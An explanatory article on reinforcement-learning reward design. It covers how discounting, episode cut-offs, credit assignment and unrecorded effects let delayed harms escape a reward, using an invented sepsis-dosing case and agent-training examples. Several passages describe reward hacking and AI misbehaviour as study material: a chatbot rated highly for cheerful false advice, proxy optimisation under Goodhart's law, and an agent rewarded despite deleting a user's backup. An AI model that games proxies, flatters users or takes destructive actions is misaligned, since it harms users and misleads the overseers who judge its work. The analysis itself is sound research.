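# Short-term proxies and delayed harms in reward design

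## How can a reward miss a harm that comes later?

Reinforcement learning trains software by scoring its actions. Each score is called a reward, and over many trials the software shifts towards the behaviour that earned higher rewards. Companies use this method to train language-model assistants and agents, and medical researchers apply it to hospital records to look for better treatment rules. In both fields, the reward is usually based on something people can observe soon after the action, such as a blood pressure reading or a user's rating. An action that scores well today may do damage a month later, and if the reward doesn't account for that damage, training will still make the action more likely.

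In an invented intensive care case, a patient has septic shock, an infection that has pushed blood pressure dangerously low. Every hour, a program sets the dose of norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. For the first 72 hours, the program earns one point for each hour in which the patient's mean arterial pressure, the average over a heartbeat, stays between 60 and 70 millimetres of mercury (mmHg). In this example, heavy doses also deprive the kidneys of blood, and in some patients the kidneys fail on the tenth day, after scoring has stopped.

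The standard vocabulary, which Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out for newcomers, fits the case directly. The program is the *agent*. The *state* is the patient's condition at a given hour; in real systems, according to Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prediction*, it may include age, vital signs, laboratory results and fluid balance. The *action* is the dose. The *policy* is the rule that picks a dose for each state, and a doctor's habits are a policy too. The *reward* is the hourly point, and the *episode* is the stretch over which the points add up, here 72 hours. The sum is the *return*, usually with later rewards counted for less:

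return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ⁷¹r₇₂

Here r₁ is the reward for the first hour, r₂ the reward for the second, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. When γ is 1, every hour counts equally, and a perfect episode is worth 72 points.

The patient wants to leave hospital alive and with working kidneys. Blood pressure is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that earns the reward in place of that outcome.

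The details are close to real practice. International treatment guidelines from the Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026) recommend an initial target of 65 mmHg and accept a range of about 5 mmHg around it, since nobody can hold the pressure at exactly one value. *POPCORN* (2020), a reinforcement learning paper, rewarded its algorithm for keeping patients at 65 mmHg. The trial protocol in *Early multimodal vasopressor strategy in septic shock (TRICYCLE)*, by Kalamar, Gorenjak and colleagues (2025), keeps the pressure at 65 mmHg or above for 72 hours and then leaves it to the clinical team. Trials tend to keep tracking outcomes after the treatment period ends, however. The Japanese trial behind *Association between time to target mean arterial pressure and 90-day mortality* maintained target pressures for up to 72 hours but counted deaths for 90 days.

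A cautious policy keeps the pressure in range for 60 of the 72 hours, and 5 in 100 patients later lose their kidneys. A heavy-handed policy keeps it in range for 71 hours, but 12 in 100 patients later lose their kidneys. The returns are 60 and 71, so training that works correctly will settle on the heavy-handed policy.

### Four ways for a harm to drop out

In the invented case, the reward misses the harm because scoring stops too early. A reward can also miss a later harm in three other ways, and they need different fixes.

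*Discounting* can shrink the penalty for a later harm to almost nothing. Suppose the hospital keeps scoring until day 30 and takes off 100 points if the kidneys fail on that day. With hourly steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty is worth about 0.07 points at the hour of the dose, 720 steps earlier, which is far less than the reward for one extra hour in range.

*The end of the episode* excludes any later harm from the return. The hospital may know that a patient started dialysis on day 10, but the episode ended a week earlier. The problem is worse for assistants, because their episode is often a single reply or conversation. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual standard of success as whatever the user endorses at the end of the turn, and adds that platforms rarely observe whether a conversation later helped with the problem that prompted it. *RLHS*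 (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a setting in which a shopping chatbot can get a high rating for cheerful but false advice, because the customer rates the conversation before finding out what the product is like.

Another failure is *missing credit assignment*, in which the harm enters the return, perhaps at full weight, but training cannot determine which action caused it. A patient's death may follow hundreds of dosing decisions, and the cause could be the dose on the second night or the infection itself. The same problem affects language-model agents, which work through a task by calling tools and reading the results. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts their typical runs at 10 to more than 100 turns, often with one reward at the end. If the run fails and training spreads that reward evenly, a wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as each of the dozens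 of correct steps after it. More data does not necessarily help. Zhang shows that when a hidden factor influences the choice of action, a log of what the agent saw, did and scored can be insufficient to determine whether the action helped or hurt. Hospital records are prone to this problem because doctors give more drug to patients who look worse, and the chart may not include everything the doctors saw.

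The last way a reward can miss a harm is through *missing records*, which can happen even when the harm isn't delayed. The harm may begin within the first hour but go unmeasured, as when a patient goes home with numb fingers that no one has tested. With assistants, the person harmed may not be the user. Anderson and colleagues point out that a system that optimises the current user's satisfaction mostly misses effects on other people.

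| Why the harm does not count | Hospital treatment | Assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting shrinks it | Kidney failure on day 30 costs 100 points, worth 0.07 at the hour of the dose | A bad follow-up survey after hundreds of exchanges barely lowers the value of the early replies | A crash thousands of steps later barely lowers the value of the shortcut behind it |
| It comes after the episode | The kidneys fail on day 10; scoring stopped at hour 72 | A shopper rates the chat, and then the wrong television arrives | The code passes its tests and fails under real traffic next month |
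| Training cannot trace it | A death lowers the score of every dose in the stay alike | A user gives up on a goal after six weeks of coaching, and any of the replies may be to blame | One wrong tool call at turn 3 shares its penalty with the correct calls after it |
| Nobody records it | Numb fingers that no one tests | A partner whom the user treats worse after taking the advice | A password that the agent leaves in a file no check opens |

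A longer episode would include the day-10 kidney failure in the return, and a higher discount factor would give the day-30 penalty more weight. Neither change would address the numb fingers. A longer episode also makes credit assignment harder, because more actions could have caused the harm.

### Looking ahead and measuring late

Designers separately set two horizons that people often conflate when they describe these failures as short-sightedness. The *optimisation horizon* is the number of steps of future reward that count towards an action's value during training, and it is set by the discount factor and the episode length. The *measurement horizon* is how long after an action the designers observe and score its effects. It depends on follow-up, such as whether anybody checks the patient's kidneys on day 10 and feeds the result back into the reward.

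The dosing program can have a long optimisation horizon, and may learn that a slightly higher dose at hour 5, which gains nothing at hour 6, prevents a dip in pressure at hour 20. Extending the horizon further would not prevent kidney damage, because the reward depends only on pressure. The heavy-handed policy earns reward in every hour that the cautious one does, and in eleven others, so no discount factor can put the cautious policy ahead.

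The reverse combination, a short optimisation horizon with a reward that accounts for later effects, also exists. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained agents with an optimisation horizon of one step, which is the same as setting γ to 0, so each action is judged only by its own immediate reward. That reward combines the ordinary reward for the step with an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. They call this myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In the hospital example, training might optimise only one hour ahead, while a kidney specialist scores each proposed dose immediately and takes points off for any that she expects to do harm by day 10.

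| | The reward reflects early effects only | The reward reflects later effects |
|---|---|---|
| **Training looks one step ahead** | A rater picks the better of two replies on the spot | A specialist scores each dose at once by what she expects it to do to the kidneys |
| **Training looks many steps ahead** | A program plans 72 hours of dosing to collect points for pressure | A program plans the whole stay to collect points for survival at 90 days |

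The specialist's score is a forecast, made before anyone sees the outcome. If she does not know that the drug harms kidneys, the reward still misses the harm. Farquhar and colleagues were concerned instead with multi-step plans that collect reward in ways no overseer understands. They state that their method does not stop a single action that merely looks good to the overseer, such as a flattering reply.

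A reward can miss later harms even when a developer says that an agent learned from "long-horizon" tasks, because the term describes how long the agent works but doesn't specify when the result is scored. An agent may work through a hundred turns, with training that credits the early turns for the final result, and still get its only score from tests that run as soon as it stops.

### A fault of scope

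*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts faulty rewards into three types, one of which includes measuring for too short a time. The paper illustrates them with road traffic. A reward has the wrong weights when it contains the right quantities in the wrong proportions, such as commute time and carbon emissions with too small a penalty for emissions. It has the wrong concept (an "ontological" error, in the paper's terms) when it uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed instead of commute time. It has the wrong scope when it measures the right quantity over too small a domain. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets. The paper's experiments, which ran small networks in simulators, are now dated, but the taxonomy has held up better. Its definition of scope covers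 time as well as space, so the dosing program's reward has the wrong scope because it leaves out the days after hour 72.

The invented reward has two of these faults, because its scope is too short and it measures the wrong concept. The hospital could correct the scope by scoring blood pressure for 90 days instead of three, but a patient on dialysis can still have a fine blood pressure. Scoring kidney function instead would correct the concept, but if the scoring still stopped at hour 72, it would miss the failures on day 10. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings (2018)* describes both problems for sepsis, noting that deaths may come days after the decisions and that a goal such as a particular blood pressure may not correlate strongly with survival.

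Discounting does not fit neatly into the scheme. It works like a wrong weight, but that weight is set in the training procedure rather than in the reward the designers wrote. Credit assignment falls outside the scheme. A hospital could write a faultless reward, measure it for years, and still end up with a bad policy because training never linked the deaths to the doses that caused them.

### When a good proxy goes bad

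In reinforcement learning, a proxy that tracked the outcome before training may stop tracking it once training optimises a policy for it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. Past records showing that patients did better when their pressure stayed in range therefore do not guarantee that the proxy will still track outcomes after training.

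*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formally defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, which in the hospital would be the doctors' ordinary practice. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising that proxy yields a policy that does worse on the true reward than the base policy. The proxy can still differ from the true reward by any amount in situations the base policy rarely reaches, and optimisation may lead into those situations. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports that in simulated environments, true performance often fell only after optimisation had passed a critical point, so an early check can miss the decline.

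Records from real patients suggest that treatment could raise blood pressure without improving survival. *Association of arterial blood pressure and vasopressor load with septic shock mortality* (Dünser, Ruokonen and colleagues, 2009) looked back at 290 patients whose average pressure had stayed at 70 mmHg or above. Within that group, higher pressure was not associated with survival at 28 days, but larger doses of vasopressors were associated with more deaths and more kidney failure. The sickest patients need the most drug, so although the analysis adjusted for severity, it cannot prove that the drug did the harm. Whether or not it did, the invented reward gives the same one point for a pressure of 65 produced by a heavy infusion as for one produced by the patient's own recovery.

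## How far ahead do discounting and episode length let an agent look?

The discount factor and the episode length set the optimisation horizon. With discounting, a reward that arrives d steps after an action has a weight of γ^d in the evaluation of that action. Over an endless episode, the weights add up to 1/(1−γ). This sum, called the *effective horizon*, is the usual rule of thumb for how many steps ahead an agent looks. For γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, but the weights decline gradually, and a reward 100 steps away still has 37% of the weight of an immediate one.

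Suppose an action brings +1 now and −10 after d steps, while doing nothing brings 0. With discount factor γ, the action is worth 1 − 10γ^d, so training favors it when 10γ^d is below 1.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) | Delay at which −10 no longer outweighs +1 | The same delay with one-hour steps | The same delay with four-hour steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 22 steps | 22 hours | 3.7 days |
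| 0.95 | 20 steps | 45 steps | 1.9 days | 7.5 days |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 230 steps | 9.6 days | 38 days |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 2,302 steps | 96 days | 384 days |

Increasing a penalty extends how far ahead the agent looks only slowly, because the discount weights shrink exponentially. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 100 stops outweighing the immediate +1 once it is 459 steps away, and a penalty of 1,000 once it is 688 steps away. In the invented hospital, the penalty for kidney failure on day 30 would have to be about 1,400 points to cancel a single point earned at the hour of the dose. The same penalty would far outweigh every other consideration if a patient's kidneys failed on the first day.

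Discounting shrinks distant benefits in the same way. Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, considers an agent that can either stay where it is and collect a small reward ε at every step, or walk H steps without reward to a place where it receives 1 at every step. Staying has the higher discounted return whenever ε is greater than γ^H. If the better place is 500 steps away and γ is 0.99, a reward of 0.007 per step is enough to make the agent stay. Denis calls a discount factor myopic if it is too low to produce the policy that stays optimal as γ approaches 1, and shows that choosing a high enough value can be arbitrarily hard without knowing the problem in advance.

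γ can also express a belief about the world. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) treat it as the probability, at each step, that the episode continues. On that reading, a dosing program with hourly steps and γ = 0.99 behaves as if every patient had a 1% chance of disappearing each hour, so that fewer than one in a thousand would remain after 30 days. That assumption is implausible for a hospital ward, but it follows from a value of γ that many designers choose for other reasons.

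### Step length and the horizon in days

The effective horizon is measured in steps, so whether it reaches a harm that arrives days later depends on how long each step lasts. At γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps, which is about 4 days if each step is an hour and about 17 days if each step is four hours. A researcher who changes the step length but not γ therefore changes the horizon in days, perhaps without noticing. To keep the 17-day horizon with one-hour steps, γ would have to rise to about 0.9975.

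Most sepsis researchers use four-hour time steps by convention. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, list 13 studies, ten of which used only four-hour steps, and trace the convention to the AI Clinician, a treatment model from 2018. They then trained policies on data from the same intensive care patients with steps of one, two, four and eight hours. The one-hour and two-hour policies did best overall, as estimated from past records.

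All of these policies used γ = 0.99 per step, so changing the step length also changed the horizon in hours. The records ran for up to 80 hours, and the only reward was 100 points for survival. At the first decision in an 80-hour record, that reward is discounted to about 0.45 of its value with one-hour steps and 0.83 with four-hour steps. This could explain some of the difference between the policies, but the experiment cannot show how much.

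For a language-model agent, a step could be one token (a word or part of a word) or one whole turn. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon would be a short paragraph if each step is a token, or 100 turns if each step is a turn.

### What happens at the end of an episode

Rewards after the end of an episode don't count under any discount factor, so even with γ set to 1, the dosing program would ignore outcomes on day 10. The time left also shrinks as the episode runs. At hour 70, the program can gain or lose points only in the few hours that remain, so it isn't penalised for a dose that destabilises the patient the next morning, as it would have been for the same dose at hour 10.

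In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) show the effect with a small problem. An agent can stay where it is for no reward, or jump for +1 into a trap where it loses a point at every later step. If the agent's input includes the time remaining, its best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump. They found similar behaviour in a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for moving forward. Given the time remaining, the robot learned to throw itself forward at the end, which they call a "photo finish", and it would have fallen over if the simulation had continued.

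Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the task really ends there. A sprinter may reasonably fall across the line, but a patient goes on living after hour 72. Many algorithms can represent the difference, because they learn a value estimate v(s), the return to expect from state s onwards. After each step, they move the estimate for the current state towards a target:

- at a true end: target = r
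- at any other step: target = r + γv(s′)

Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the state that follows. A patient's death is a true end because no more rewards can come. When an episode ends only because it reached the time limit, the designer can use either formula. Training with target = r treats the state at the time limit as worthless, whatever the patient's condition, while target = r + γv(s′) adds a discounted estimate of the rewards that would have followed.

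Pardo and colleagues recommend the estimate for tasks that have no natural time limit. In their experiments, a robot trained with it on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

The correction can miss delayed harm because it estimates value from rewards recorded inside episodes. A hopping robot is in much the same position at step 200 as at step 50, so earlier experience shows what is likely to come next. In the invented case, no 72-hour episode reaches day 10, so the program would estimate only how many more blood pressure points the patient would earn.

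### Moving a late outcome to the last step

Researchers using hospital records often know how a patient fared long after the detailed record stopped. They can attach that outcome to the last recorded step, as if it had happened then. With four-hour steps, a death 90 days after the first decision is 540 steps away, so at γ = 0.99 its weight at that decision is 0.99^540, or about 0.004. If the death is instead attached to the end of a three-day stay, about 18 steps away, its weight is about 0.83. At the first decision, a 100-point penalty for the death then counts for about 83 points instead of less than half a point.

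In *Machine learning-guided early treatment of sepsis*, Brant, Kennedy and colleagues (2021) used records from 14 hospitals. Their four-hour time steps stopped 48 hours after sepsis began, but they chose rewards and penalties to maximise survival at 90 days. Putting nearer outcomes at the end of the record is also an established practice. The review *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* describes an earlier sepsis model that gave its survival reward at the final time step.

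This fixes the discounting problem and includes a harm from outside the episode in the return. It also separates the two horizons, since the agent needs to look only 18 steps ahead during training to account for an outcome measured at 90 days. It is an easy and sensible fix when learning from old records.

This approach works only for outcomes that somebody recorded, so a survey of deaths at 90 days would not detect numb fingers. It also hides when the harm happened, because a death on day 4 and a death on day 89 become the same event at the same step. Credit assignment becomes harder too, because the result reflects both the 18 dosing decisions and whatever happened to the patient in the following 87 days, including treatment on other wards and new infections.

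### Why designers keep horizons short

If late harms matter, that is a reason to set γ close to 1. The main argument against doing so is that an agent usually plans with an inaccurate model of the world, and the model's errors build up as the agent looks further ahead.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, separate the discount factor used to choose a policy from the one used to judge it. They generated 1,000 small random problems, each with 10 states and 2 actions, and always judged policies at γ = 0.99, an effective horizon of 100 steps. For each problem, they estimated a model from between 5 and 50 short runs of experience and found the best policy in that model for each of several discount factors. They then measured how much worse each policy did in the real problem than the true optimum. As the planning discount factor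 increased, this loss first fell and then rose. On average, the best discount factor for planning was between about 0.4 and 0.65, an effective horizon of two or three steps, and it rose as the data increased.

The explanation is overfitting. When γ is 0, only one policy can be optimal (barring ties): the one that takes the highest immediate reward in every state. As γ rises, more policies become optimal under some possible model of the world. With 10 states and 2 actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies can be optimal when γ is close enough to 1. Choosing among so many with little data makes it likely that the winner merely looked good by luck. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is no greater than

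(γₑ − γ)R / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) × √(log(2SAN/δ) / 2n)

where γₑ is the judging discount factor, R the largest possible reward, S and A the numbers of states and actions, N the number of policies that can be optimal at γ, and n the number of samples for each action in each state. The left-hand term is the price of looking less far than the judge does, and it vanishes when γ = γₑ. The right-hand term is the price of a poor model. Its factor of 1/(1 − γ)² is 100 times larger at γ = 0.99 than at 0.9, though more data brings the whole term down.

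This result is strong evidence about planning with noisy models, but it is a weak guide to delayed harm. The random problems give some reward at nearly every step, and none was designed to have a disaster 200 steps after a tempting action. In a problem like that, a planner with a three-step horizon would avoid overfitting but still cause the disaster.

Recent work on learned simulators, which predict the results of actions, is consistent with Jiang and colleagues' findings. In *HaM-World* (2026), the best planning horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four control tasks. Planning 20 steps ahead instead of the standard 6 lowered performance on three of them by 8.8% to 85.8%. The planner observes the real state again after every step, so it can correct its course without a long forecast, but this does not help with damage that stays invisible until it is too late to correct.

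Short horizons also make training more stable. Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks*, trained simulated robots on tasks of up to 2,000 steps, where the goal was to maximise the undiscounted total reward. At γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of about 0.00004, yet policies trained with discounting achieved higher undiscounted totals than policies trained without it. The sum of 2,000 undiscounted rewards varies so much from run to run that the standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), had difficulty learning from it.

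Li and colleagues then changed PPO so that it estimated the spread of returns as well as their average, and made more cautious updates where the spread was wide. With γ = 1, this version matched or beat ordinary discounted PPO on all three tasks. It improved most clearly on a task where the robot had to reach 15 zones, each with its own deadline, and so sometimes had to pass up a nearby reward. On that task at least, discounting had masked a training problem while making the agent's decisions worse.

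### What discounting can cost

*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) proves that discounting can make it optimal never to reach a reachable goal. In its example, six positions in a row are numbered 0 to 5. The agent starts at 0, the goal is at 5, and a step from position x costs x + 1. Walking to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, after which the costs stop. Pushing against the wall at position 0 costs 1 per step forever. With γ = 0.9, pushing against the wall has a discounted cost of 10 and the walk has one of about 11.4, so the optimal policy is to stay at the wall.

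The goal is only five steps away, well inside the effective horizon of ten, but the agent avoids it because discounting caps the total penalty for delay at 10, however long the delay lasts. A treatment policy could put off an unpleasant but curative operation for the same reason. Raising the discount factor to 0.95 is enough to send the agent to the goal, but Georgiev and colleagues regard tuning γ as a heuristic. They would rather state the real penalties and let the task end when the agent reaches its goal.

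Raising γ can also make a policy worse before it makes it better. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a fork where the left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately and the right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50. The right branch is worth 50γ − 50γ². At γ = 0.2 that is 8, so the agent goes left. At γ = 0.5 it is 12.5, so the agent goes right, because the loss comes one step after the gain and counts half as much. At γ = 0.9 it is 4.5, and the agent goes left again. A designer who slightly lengthens a very short horizon may therefore lead the agent to pursue a delayed gain while still heavily discounting the harm that follows.

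Samiei and colleagues also found that the best effective horizon varied by task. In small grid worlds, it was 16 to 32 steps for collecting scattered rewards, and anything from 32 to 512 for reaching a distant goal past hazards. To handle this variation, they learn several value estimates at once, each with its own discount factor, and train a small network to set each estimate's weight in each state. The agent's score stayed between 36 and 40 out of 40 as the task changed twice during training. On the last task, though, the network gave more weight to poor discount factors in five of the runs.

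Fedus and colleagues had earlier combined several discount factors for a different purpose, to imitate how people and animals discount. If the risk of the episode ending is uncertain, the appropriate weight after t steps can be 1/(1 + kt), which falls much more slowly in the long run than γ^t. With k = 0.01, the 100-point penalty for kidney failure on day 30 would be worth about 12 points at the hour of the dose, compared with 0.07 points under exponential discounting with γ = 0.99.

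### Access to the whole horizon

In *Completion vs Optimality*, Maass and Janzen (2026) tested what happens without discounting (γ = 1). They trained policies on a simulated bricklayer's career, which runs from age 16 to 65 in 49 yearly steps. Each year, the policy divides the bricklayer's time among seven activities and sets how hard to work at each. Laying blocks pays best and does the most damage to the knees. The damage accumulates, but the pain signal carries almost no information until the damage is well advanced. A career ends early if laying blocks takes up less than 15% of the worker's time over five years.

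They score policies separately on completion and optimality, which a single return would not distinguish. A policy achieves *completion* if the career lasts to 65. A policy that does so achieves *optimality* if it also matches a reference solution, which they computed by working backwards from the final year. They measure the shortfall by the condition of the knee cartilage at the end, on a scale where 1 is undamaged.

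Ordinary PPO failed to complete careers, which ended at an average age of 27.8. Maass and Janzen then replaced the early exit during training with a yearly penalty for laying too few blocks, so that the policy could experience all 49 years. The penalty did not keep the time spent laying blocks above the minimum. When they restored the real rule for testing, careers ended even earlier, at 24.7 on average, and half of the 20 runs ended at 21, the earliest age possible.

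Fixing the worker's division of time to match the reference solution got every run to 65, even without the extra access to later years. But the policies still had to choose how hard to work, and 8 of 10 learned to work as hard as possible from the first year and slow down as the damage mounted. Their final cartilage score was 0.523, compared with 0.794 for the reference.

A longer training horizon did not close that gap. Policies trained on 13, 20, 30 or 49 years scored within 0.001 of each other. Within the first 1% of training, the eight runs had settled on maximum effort at the start of the career, when the knees were undamaged and hard work brought an immediate gain. The return included later years at full weight, but the policies formed this habit before they learned much from those years.

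| | Bricklayer, 49 years | Basketball player, 20 seasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average age at exit, ordinary PPO | 27.8 | 22.6 |
| Average age at exit, with access to the full horizon | 24.7 | 21.2 |
| Age at exit, with time shares fixed | 65 (full career) | 38 (full career) |
| Runs that settled on early maximum effort | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Cartilage gap in those runs | 0.271 | 0.150 |

The basketball simulation shares most of its code with the bricklayer one, so it is a weak replication. The early exits are poor evidence about delayed harm because the rule about laying blocks caused them while the knees were still in fairly good condition. The optimality result is more relevant, but it uses cartilage as a proxy for return, and one of the ten bricklayer runs finished with healthier knees than the reference, at 0.825, by working less hard. When Maass and Janzen started the bricklayer policy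 at low effort, 4 of 10 runs departed from the usual pattern, up from 2 of 10, but two of those four still learned to work at full effort in the first year.

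## Why not wait and reward the late outcome itself?

A hospital that cares about survival could drop blood pressure from the reward and score each patient once, by whether they are alive on day 90. Training would then optimise the outcome the hospital wants, at least where the harm shows up as a death. But the scores would arrive late, each would provide little information about the treatment, and the training algorithm would still have to determine which of many doses affected the outcome.

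### Learning from outcomes that arrive late

Suppose the invented hospital starts treating two patients with septic shock a day, and its program updates its policy as scores come in. Until the first score arrives, every patient gets the starting policy, however bad it is. That means about six patients with a 72-hour reward, about 180 with a 90-day reward, and about 730 with a reward based on one-year survival.

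Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi (2023), in *Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how much such a wait can cost. They measure the cost as *regret*, which adds up, over all episodes, the gap between the best possible expected return and the expected return of the policy in use. In their model, the learner chooses a policy for each episode, but the record of that episode comes back only after a random delay, counted in episodes, with an average of E[τ]. They study algorithms that explore by giving uncertain actions the benefit of the doubt. If such an algorithm waits for a batch of new records before it changes its policy, then with high probability, and leaving out constants and minor terms,

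regret ≤ (1 + 1/α) × (bound without delay) + H²SA × E[τ] / log(1 + 1/α)

where H is the number of steps in an episode, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and α sets how often the algorithm updates. The added term grows in proportion to the average delay but not with the number of episodes. A delay therefore costs a limited amount of bad treatment, which matters less and less as the program treats more patients. In simulations with average delays of up to 500 episodes, the extra regret did rise in a straight line with the delay.

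The penalty is smaller if only the reward is late. For example, a hospital can see immediately how a patient's blood pressure responds to a dose, but learn only months later that the patient died. When only the reward is delayed, Howson and colleagues expect an added term of about HSA × E[τ], which they prove for one algorithm.

These results assume that the environment stays the same while the outcomes come in. A real hospital changes its antibiotics and its admission rules, so a death last spring may be weak evidence about patients this winter. The program may also have replaced its policy by the time an outcome arrives. Howson and colleagues' algorithms can still use the old outcome, because they learn how patients respond to each dose, whichever policy chose it. The usual training methods for language models depend more on fresh data. They reweight each old action by how likely the current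 policy is to take it compared with the old policy, and the reweighting becomes less reliable as the two policies diverge.

Researchers who learn from old hospital records don't have to wait, because the records already include the 90-day outcomes, but they still face the other two problems.

### How many patients a late outcome takes

Suppose 20% of patients die under one policy and 22% under another. A trial with the usual 5% two-sided test and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists, needs

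(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.22 × 0.78) / 0.02² ≈ 6,500 patients in each group.

If the trial compares blood pressure instead, and the policies differ by 5 mmHg with a standard deviation of 15 between patients, it needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 15² / 5² ≈ 140 patients in each group.

At two patients a day, the hospital would need about 18 years for the first trial and less than five months for the second. The first takes so much longer because 2 percentage points of mortality is about a twentieth of a standard deviation, while 5 mmHg is a third of one, and the number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference in standard deviations. Detecting a mortality difference of 1 point would take about 25,600 patients in each group.

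The two trials answer different questions, since the blood pressure trial can show that a policy raises blood pressure without showing whether anyone lives longer. But the same sample-size problem is worse for a learning algorithm. A trial compares two complete policies, whereas training has to compare doses within each kind of patient, so each comparison has fewer records and usually a smaller effect to detect.

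### Finding the actions responsible

Pignatelli and colleagues define credit assignment as the problem of estimating an action's influence on an outcome from a finite amount of experience. Algorithms measure influence in several ways, and a common one is the *advantage*:

advantage = q(s, a) − v(s)

Here q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, and v(s) is the expected return from that state when the policy makes its usual choice. If 80% of patients in a given state survive under the usual policy, 78% survive after a heavy dose, and survival earns 100 points, the heavy dose has an advantage of 78 − 80 = −2.

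An action can be part of a successful episode without influencing the outcome. Pignatelli and colleagues give the example of an agent whose first move settles whether it gets the reward. Every later move is then optimal, but none deserves credit, because any other move would have done as well. This may not matter to a designer who only wants a policy that works, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know which dose harmed the kidneys.

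Delay makes an action's influence harder to detect, and delay arises in two ways. Sometimes an action leads to reward only if the right actions follow, as when an agent picks up a key that it must later use to open a door. In other cases the outcome is already settled but nobody sees it until later, as when kidney damage from the second night shows up on day 10. Nothing the program does in between affects that outcome, so a good method would ignore those actions. Many methods instead give more credit to recent actions, so they would tend to attribute the failure to the last doses before it.

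An action may also have little influence on the outcome, even when the outcome comes soon. Some patients will die of their infection whatever the dose, and others would recover regardless. Pignatelli and colleagues measure this influence by how much knowing the action improves a prediction of the return. If it improves the prediction much at only a few rare decisions, there is almost nothing to learn from most of the data. Hourly dosing is probably like this, because the dose in a single hour usually changes a patient's chance of survival very little.

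The remaining difficulty is that many routes can lead to the same outcome. One patient may survive on early fluids and little norepinephrine, and another on later fluids and more norepinephrine. This makes a successful policy easier to find, but the learning algorithm often stops exploring after it finds a few successful routes, so it never learns the value of the rest. Two routes that both end in survival also earn the same *terminal reward*, a reward given only at the end of the episode, even if one leaves patients with numb fingers.

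### One score for a whole run

Developers of language-model agents often train on a terminal reward anyway. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as "rapidly becoming the standard for agentic training". The agent attempts the same task several times, and training compares each run's score R with the group's:

advantage of a run = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

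Suppose two of eight runs pass the tests and score 1, while the other six score 0. Each successful run gets an advantage of about +1.62 and each failed run about −0.54, and training applies that number to every token the agent wrote in the run. In one software engineering set-up that Zhang cites, a run averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If the agent deleted the user's backup at turn 12 of a successful run, the tokens for the deletion get the same +1.62 as the tokens for the bug fix. If all eight runs get the same score, every advantage is zero and the outcome provides no training signal.

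Rewarding only the final outcome penalizes the good steps in a failed run along with the bad ones. *STEP* (2025) shows examples of agents operating computers and phones in which failed runs took steps similar to those in successful runs until one wrong decision.

The uniform score adds noise, but much of it evens out over many runs. A sensible step that appears in failed runs also appears in successful ones and gets a bonus there. If deleting the backup does not affect the tests, it will on average be neither encouraged nor discouraged. That does not protect the user, but better credit assignment for the same score would not fix this, because the problem is what the tests measure.

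Pernot and Retault (2026) measured that noise in *Drowning in Routine*. They call a turn *routine* if every possible action leads to the same distribution of final scores, and *critical* otherwise. For a coding agent, choosing which file to patch is critical, but running the whole test suite instead of the one failing test is close to routine. When training applies one score to the whole run, each routine turn pushes the policy in a random direction. These pushes average to zero, but their variance grows with the number of routine turns. A method that estimates an advantage for each turn avoids this noise because it gives routine turns an advantage of zero. Under several assumptions, including perfect value estimates, they prove that this method improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor proportional to 1/√ρ, where ρ is the share of turns that are critical.

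They tested this in an artificial maze of doors where they could set ρ exactly:

| Share of turns that matter | Signal-to-noise ratio with turn-level credit, relative to one score per run | Training steps needed with one score per run, relative to turn-level credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 51 | 17.41 times | 2.14 times |
| All | 2.30 times | 1.02 times |

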